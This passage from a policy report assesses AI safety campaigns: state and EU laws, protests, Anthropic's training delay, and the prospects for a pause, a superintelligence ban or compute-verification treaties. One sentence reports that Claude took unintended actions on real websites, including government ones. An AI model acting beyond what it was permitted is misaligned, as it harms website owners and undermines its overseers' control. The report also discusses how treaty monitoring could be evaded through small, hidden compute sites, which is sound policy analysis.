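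This is better evidence about commercial value than the eight historical demands, because the author, the governor and the technology stayed the same. Companies fought a bill that could have kept a product off the market, and several accepted one that mostly required documents. The comparison is imperfect because by the second bill, a year later, the largest developers had begun publishing safety frameworks voluntarily and European rules required similar documents.

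That history also suggests SB 53 changed the companies' behaviour only a little. Wiener's office said the bill would turn voluntary commitments into law, and its supporters called the requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". But the law makes it harder for a company to quietly abandon its commitments when a competitor pulls ahead.

SB 53 is the clearest indirect success of any AI safety campaign so far. Newsom announced an expert group in his message vetoing SB 1047, and Wiener based SB 53 on the group's report. The youth group Encode and other campaigners sponsored the new bill. Without their work on SB 1047, California would probably not have passed a law like SB 53 by 2025.

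It is too early to judge compliance. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported the bill, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied this. The state's first yearly summary of incidents is not due until 2027.

SB 53's computing threshold of 10^26 operations may already be out of date. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations than that to train. SB 53 does not require a safety report for a model below the threshold. Newsom's objection to SB 1047 therefore also applies to SB 53, which he signed. California's technology department must advise the legislature by 1 January 2027 on whether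 to change the law's definition of a frontier model.

### New York, Europe and the effort to override state laws

New York followed much the same path as California in a single year. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations. An industry group with ties to Google argued that the bill was too broad and could conflict with federal policy. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's SB 53 and cut the maximum penalty to $3 million. It is due to take effect in January 2027.

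The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further than either state law. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10^25 operations, must also test for severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the Act lets the European Commission fine developers from August 2026.

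Google DeepMind had argued that Europe should regulate particular uses of AI and not classify general-purpose models as "high-risk". Legislators compromised by creating a separate, lighter set of duties for these models. Transformer credits the Act's testing and transparency requirements to safety advocates working within regulatory bodies. But the Commission's original 2021 proposal had hardly mentioned general-purpose models, and the success of ChatGPT did much to put them on the agenda. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying other parts of the Act, mainly the rules for high-risk uses.

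The main threat to the US state laws comes from the federal government. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the measure. AI safety groups had lobbied against it, along with Republican governors, child-safety groups and musicians who wanted to keep state laws against voice cloning. Because the alliance was so broad and the vote so lopsided, safety campaigners probably made little difference to the result.

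The effort to override state AI laws continued after the Senate vote. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge these laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept them. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national law that would override many state rules. A president can use an executive order to start lawsuits and withhold money, but only Congress or the courts can override a state law.

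AI companies and investors have paid for campaigns on both sides. In August 2025, backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a network of political funds with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation. Anthropic has said it would prefer federal rules to differing state laws but did not want to wait for the federal government to act.

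### Deepfakes and data centres

Legislators have acted fastest against sexual deepfakes, realistic fake images of real people. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish such images without the person's consent and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The House passed it 409 to 2.

This demand was narrow. It didn't affect other image generators or threaten any large company's main product. The public could also see the victims, including a Texas teenager whose classmate had circulated fake nude pictures of her. Victims, parents and child-safety groups did most of the campaigning. Incidents also pushed governments to act. In January 2026 users of xAI's chatbot Grok produced large numbers of sexualised images of women and children, and the following month a British law making it a crime to create intimate deepfakes without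 consent took effect.

Local campaigns have stopped some data centres, which house the computers used to train and run AI. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large project, and St. Charles, Missouri, paused applications for a year. Data Center Watch, a research project, estimated that local opposition had blocked $18 billion worth of American projects and delayed another $46 billion worth by March 2025.

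Residents mostly objected to electricity bills, water use and noise, so these decisions are weak evidence of support for AI safety. A council can also only block projects within its own boundaries, and the Tucson developer, for example, kept pursuing the project outside the city limits. Local refusals may raise costs and slow construction, but a company can train the same model somewhere else.

Safety campaigners disagree about whether to join forces with such groups. Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, thinks a varied movement can work if its parts share a goal, as climate campaigners do. The writer Anton Leicht expects a broad AI coalition to settle on misguided or unworkable proposals. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (da Rui and Fournes), PauseAI's leaders say they want to keep their movement focused on catastrophic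 risk and separate from general hostility to AI.

### Public opinion and the protest movement

Most Americans want AI development to be slower or more closely controlled. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), AP-NORC reported that 64 per cent of adults held that view and 8 per cent thought development was too slow. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

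The campaigners' own polls are less reliable. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) asked 1,004 likely voters to choose between pairs of opposing statements. Eighty per cent preferred human control with strong oversight and limits, and 10 per cent preferred fast development with light regulation. Voters who wanted moderate rules had to pick one extreme or say they were unsure. In the same survey, 69 per cent wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe.

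The Institute has also overstated its results. Its president, Max Tegmark, said at the launch of the superintelligence statement that 95 per cent of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. The poll had found that 5 per cent supported the existing, largely unregulated development of AI. The other 95 per cent may have wanted anything from modest safety rules to a complete ban, or had no opinion. The better figure is the 64 per cent who wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

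Few of these people have protested. PauseAI's leaders describe a London march of about 300 people as the largest AI safety protest up to mid-2026. The nuclear freeze, with similar or somewhat higher support in polls, drew perhaps a million marchers and still failed. PauseAI had groups in more than 15 countries but had spent less than $600,000 in three years, and its money would last only until October 2026. Some of its allies are much richer. The Future of Life Institute, for example, announced a multimillion-dollar national campaign for AI regulation in February 2026.

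PauseAI thinks politicians don't act because they rarely hear from worried voters. At its conference in Brussels, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with the group's position but asked for more public support. The group therefore wants an organisation ready for a trigger event. One sympathetic politician is weak evidence for this plan, but the cases of the ozone hole and BSE support it somewhat.

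Other activists have pressured companies directly. In 2025 a few people in San Francisco, London and India went on hunger strike against the development of superintelligence. One of them, Michael Trazzi, spent a week outside Google DeepMind's office. That November OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat by a person linked to Stop AI, a protest group. Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence. Confrontation can help moderate groups by drawing attention to an issue, but violence could discredit the whole movement.

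### Restraint in late 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making a model's behaviour match its developers' intentions). This was a voluntary version of the pause that the 2023 letter had asked of every laboratory, though much shorter. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

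The six-week delay will probably make little difference to the technology. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect would be small because Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research and its competitors have not agreed to wait.

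Outside campaigners do not seem to have caused the delay, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. Pressure from employees is a more likely influence, since Axios had reported six days earlier that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some of these employees may have got their concerns from the campaigns' organisers, but nobody has shown this. A company that had just sold shares to the public also had commercial reasons to avoid a disaster.

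Some other restraint resulted more clearly from incidents. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. In response, it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, a step no campaign had demanded.

Governments now use some of the campaigners' language. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026) proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, risk disclosure and independent checks, which Britain would pursue while leading the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Burnham indicated that these principles should come before a British AI law.

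Campaigners may have influenced Burnham's position. By December 2025 the British group ControlAI had persuaded more than 100 parliamentarians to support binding rules on the most powerful AI. But Burnham also warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and rapid progress during 2026 gave him enough reason to worry even without a campaign. The promise to keep humans in control does not yet require companies to do anything.

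President Trump was even less specific after meeting President Xi in Shenzhen that November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), he said only that they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed. Rivalry explains this agreement better than protest does, since each government fears what the other might build and neither wants an accident to start a crisis. Rivalry also makes both governments reluctant to slow down first.

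## What the record predicts for a pause, a superintelligence ban and smaller demands

Incident reporting and outside testing have the best prospects of the main demands that AI safety campaigners are still pressing, and a global pause on frontier training has the worst. Eight historical cases are too few to assign probabilities, but this ranking is consistent with the features that seemed to help earlier demands and with California's choice between two AI bills.

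The table scores each demand by the same rules as the historical ones, with "partly" for mixed cases. It lists the demands from most to least likely to be adopted.

| Pending demand | Narrow scope | Low military value | Low commercial value | Easy to verify | Few parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make large developers report serious incidents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Require outside testing of frontier models | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
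| Delay the use of new models in AI research | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Cap training runs by treaty, with inspections | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Ban superintelligence | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Pause frontier training worldwide | No | No | No | No | Yes |

### Reasons for the ranking

Incident reporting comes first because it takes no product off the market, and California and the European Union already require some of it. A company could hide an incident inside its own systems more easily than one that affects somebody else's website.

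Some in the AI industry support outside testing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes compulsory tests by government agencies or licensed organisations, and resident evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. In September 2026 six AI firms signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House is considering whether to make it binding (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). Companies will probably resist testing more if a bad result can keep a model off the market. That could have happened under California's SB 1047, and Amodei's proposal would give the government the power to do it.

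The third demand concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their successors. Amodei suggests that a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. The developer could still sell the new model and do research with the old one, so it would have a close substitute for what it gave up. But a government that thinks it is in a race will not want its researchers to wait, and outsiders would struggle to tell which model the researchers were using.

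A treaty that caps training runs would need at least the United States and China to agree to it and admit inspectors. It is therefore less likely to succeed than anything one legislature can pass alone.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a congressional bill to ban superintelligence on 23 September 2026. It would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). The ban would be permanent (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026), whereas the 2025 statement would have lifted its ban once scientists and the public agreed.

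The ban ranks above a pause only because nobody sells superintelligence yet. Governments could sign a loosely worded ban while giving up little right away, much as China offered to ban autonomous weapons that hardly any army would want. A pause would probably rank higher on compliance, because it is easier to tell whether a company has started a large training run than whether its model counts as superintelligent.

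A pause would require companies to give up their next product and governments to give up a possible military advantage. Amodei calls it "both infeasible and undesirable", even while asking the industry to slow down. PauseAI's alternative, a halt by Nvidia, TSMC or ASML, needs only one company to agree, but this does not help much because that company would give up a large part of its sales.

### What chips, buildings and power use reveal

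New chips would be the easiest thing for inspectors to track. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that the chips TSMC makes also need fast memory, which only three firms produce. Nobody could build a secret factory for such chips today, and inspectors at these companies' factories could record each chip and follow it to a registered data centre.

Chips already in use are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI searched for large AI data centres using permits, company documents and satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch located sites holding only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, but traced 15.7 million to an owner. Governments could do better with spies and legal powers, but between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner.

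Satellites can reliably spot a data centre by its cooling equipment if it uses more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Smaller sites look much like ordinary buildings.

AI training is much harder to recognise than a reactor under construction. Electricity records can show that a building draws 10 megawatts day and night, but not what its computers are doing. AI Impacts observes that a data centre training an AI may look the same as one updating a search engine.

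Inspectors have to go inside data centres to learn more. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates these visits as possible now, but they need a lot of staff and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a judgement that the most thorough audits, which could catch a company actively deceiving its auditors, are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a less intrusive check, in which a trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be less than 300 kilometres away. This shows roughly where the chip is, but not what it is computing. The United States could use the method to enforce its export controls, which would also test it for a later treaty.

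### Why a fixed computing threshold may not last

Most treaty proposals rely on very large training runs needing very large sites. That reasoning weakened in December 2026, when Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of that year's Claude models had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026).

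Suppose, as a rough estimate, that an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, about 40 per cent of its theoretical maximum. A site with 10,000 of them, about the smallest that satellites reliably find, would take 29 days to reach 10^25 operations and 290 days to reach 10^26. A site with only 1,000 chips, which satellites could easily miss, would reach 10^25 in 290 days, so a developer could break a cap of 10^25 without being noticed. Raising the cap to 10^26, however, would have allowed most of the 2026 Claude models.

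The LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring computing power. One reply pointed out that McCandlish had said "most" models, so the strongest may have used more. Anthropic also believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, who may therefore still need larger runs. Both points suggest a cap would work for somewhat longer, but training methods spread and the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling.

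National laws can handle this better than treaties can. Legislators know who the large developers are and can lower the threshold. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June, IT之家 reports, although this would bring more of its own models under the rules. Under a treaty, a lower threshold means inspectors have many more buildings to search. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites is the first part of enforcement to fail as thresholds drop, while tracking new chips and monitoring registered sites remain workable.

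A treaty could instead limit the total computing a company uses for research. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing about fourfold a year, as Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Developing a frontier model evidently takes far more computing than the final training run alone.

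OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers would agree not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but warned that loss does not reflect the second stage of training, which teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. Outsiders also cannot measure loss without the company's help.

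### Research is harder to see than training

A cap on training would not stop researchers from finding more efficient methods. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study which found that developers had worked out about half of the innovations behind two leading models with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. No known method could find every cluster that small. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so frontier researchers would still need bigger and more visible clusters.

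Scher lists 28 ways to check on research, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews, and automated review of a company's code. Several rely on people, and perhaps tens of thousands of researchers have the relevant skills. If AI systems take over the work, fewer people will be able to report a secret project.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest making each company log what its chips are doing and publish the share of computing that goes to each use. In their example, a company cuts research on new capabilities from 66 to 20 per cent of its computing and uses most of the rest to serve customers. They concede that basic disclosure would be too easy to cheat, but think stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 per cent. The scheme would work only for companies that inspectors already know about.

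Outside evaluators also have to convince people who have not seen the evidence. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A rival government would be unlikely to accept a verdict with that much of the key evidence withheld.

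### What nuclear inspection suggests about timing

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, was founded in 1957. Its early inspections covered little more than research reactors. They later covered every nuclear site a country declared, but Iraq still came close to building a bomb in secret. Governments took until 1997 to agree on much stronger inspection rules. Even then, it was an Iranian opposition group that publicly exposed Iran's secret programme in 2002, as Wasil and colleagues recount.

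Baker found that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. Baker therefore recommends starting with an incomplete system for AI and developing ways to inspect chips without exposing the data and software on them. Baker expects that, with this preparation, the main obstacles would be no worse than those nuclear negotiators overcame.

AI inspectors could borrow from this experience, so they may not need forty years. But the number of chips needed for a dangerous AI model may shrink every year, whereas a nuclear bomb still needs kilograms of enriched uranium or plutonium, as it did in 1945. If governments wait for a crisis before they start building an inspection system, it may be out of date by the time it works.

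### Do general-purpose technologies always spread?

Some people think all these demands will fail in the end because AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity or printing, with uses throughout the economy. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), Mustafa Suleyman argued that for such technologies "proliferation is the default". The Ottoman Empire resisted printing in Turkish until 1727, and Japan kept most foreigners out for more than two centuries, but both eventually gave way.

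Harrison replies that even if every useful technology eventually spreads, a society can still delay one for a long time, and a short pause might be enough for safety. Harrison also thinks electricity and printing are poor comparisons because individual inventors developed them, whereas a handful of very rich companies build frontier AI.

Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, doubts that economic value makes a technology inevitable. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace adds that shared beliefs, stigma and professional norms can help people coordinate without a world government.

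Suleyman is probably right about the long run, but that does not rule out a pause of a few years. His examples are of societies that resisted a technology alone while others gained from it, which is the problem a treaty is supposed to solve. Grace's examples show that restraint is common, but in most of them a regulator or a profession already had the power to say no. Governments also did not expect that delaying a technology such as a vaccine would make them lose a war.

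### Rivals, latecomers and customers

Competition between the United States and China is a more serious obstacle. Rival powers have accepted limits before, as in the test ban and the 1987 missile treaty, but they have also rejected terms that favoured one side. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. One study reviewed by Hatz concludes that the Soviet Union rejected it because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The study also argues that the 1970 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other.

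Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while still restricting its access to advanced chips. Chinese leaders could reasonably see this as another Baruch Plan. An agreement would be easier if both governments believed that nobody could control a superintelligence, because neither would then gain by building one in secret. The pledge to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches was possible without inspections because neither side would gain by secretly breaking it. Neither government has yet acted as though it believes superintelligence would be uncontrollable.

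The small number of leading developers helps for now, since six companies were enough for the White House accord. But some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which lets anyone with suitable computers run the model. No later agreement can recall those copies. A pause could stop developers from publishing the weights of new frontier models, so it would achieve more if it came before latecomers caught up. The laser ban benefited from similar timing.

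AI companies also have customers and investors who expect better products. DuPont came to support limits on CFCs because it could sell the replacements, but a company that stops training has only its existing models to sell. It would lose less under a rule that bound every competitor than by stopping alone. The leading company might welcome such a rule, while those behind would object that it kept them there, much as Reagan objected that a nuclear freeze would keep the United States behind the Soviet Union.

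### Winnable demands may be too weak

The demands at the top of the ranking are there largely because they take little away, so they may also do little to reduce the danger. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that one of the milder restraints, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for every improved model from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. It would delay the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, and that this probably requires a deal with China because the American lead is much shorter.

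These figures come from a model with wide uncertainty. Amodei disagrees about how much time is needed, and thinks careful development can make the risks very small without a pause. He and Lifland disagree about how hard it is to make AI safe, which the history of other campaigns cannot settle. The winnable demands might be nearly enough if Amodei is right, but if Lifland is right, campaigners could win the top three and still fail to prevent a disaster.

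Partial compliance may also help less with AI than with earlier technologies. If nine armies out of ten give up landmines, far fewer people step on them, but one AI developer in ten ignoring a safety rule may still build a system that endangers everyone. AI Impacts therefore warns that restraining AI as successfully as nuclear power might not be enough.

Campaigners disagree about whether to accept small wins. Supporters can cite the ozone treaty, which began with a modest cut and grew into a complete phase-out. Sceptics can cite the 1963 test ban, which let nuclear testing continue underground, and the weak US federal rule on labelling genetically modified food, which replaced state laws.

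The ozone treaty had regular scientific reviews, a procedure for tightening its limits, and an industry that came to profit from those limits. The test ban had none of these, and it removed the most visible harm. By this standard, incident reporting is a promising small win, because each report gives legislators new evidence. Outside testing could also lead to further measures, especially if it covers models that companies use only internally. Otherwise, companies could keep their riskiest work out of sight, as the nuclear powers did with their tests.

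The White House accord looks more likely to relieve pressure, because it lets politicians say they have acted but does not yet give anyone the power to demand more. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The writer Zvi Mowshowitz has a similar worry about companies leading voluntarily. Amodei hopes Anthropic's good practices will push competitors to match them, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even the best current practices "woefully inadequate".

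### Events that would change the forecast

A serious accident that investigators traced to a frontier model would make every demand in the table more likely to succeed. Outside testing would probably benefit first, because a bill could be ready within weeks and the public would ask why nobody had checked the model. A pause would gain more if a similar accident seemed likely at any company. If the cause was a small model that anyone could download, legislators might restrict publishing weights and leave large training runs alone.

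A federal law could strengthen or weaken the two most winnable demands. Amodei and Mowshowitz want Congress to set a minimum standard for frontier AI that states can exceed. If Congress instead overrode state laws and put little in their place, campaigners would lose much of what they have won since 2023.

The most encouraging sign for a treaty would be an actual inspection. If the United States and China let each other's experts visit even one data centre, or tested the chip-location method together, they would have the kind of incomplete system that Baker recommends. Another joint statement about human control would matter much less. If training keeps getting cheaper, secret sites would become smaller and more numerous, which would make a treaty harder to achieve and enforce.

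Leading developers could also change their view. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. If a developer announced that it was stopping for this reason, and gave evidence that other laboratories could check, governments might decide that they had less to gain from winning the race. A pause would then be more likely, even if campaigners had not narrowed their demand.
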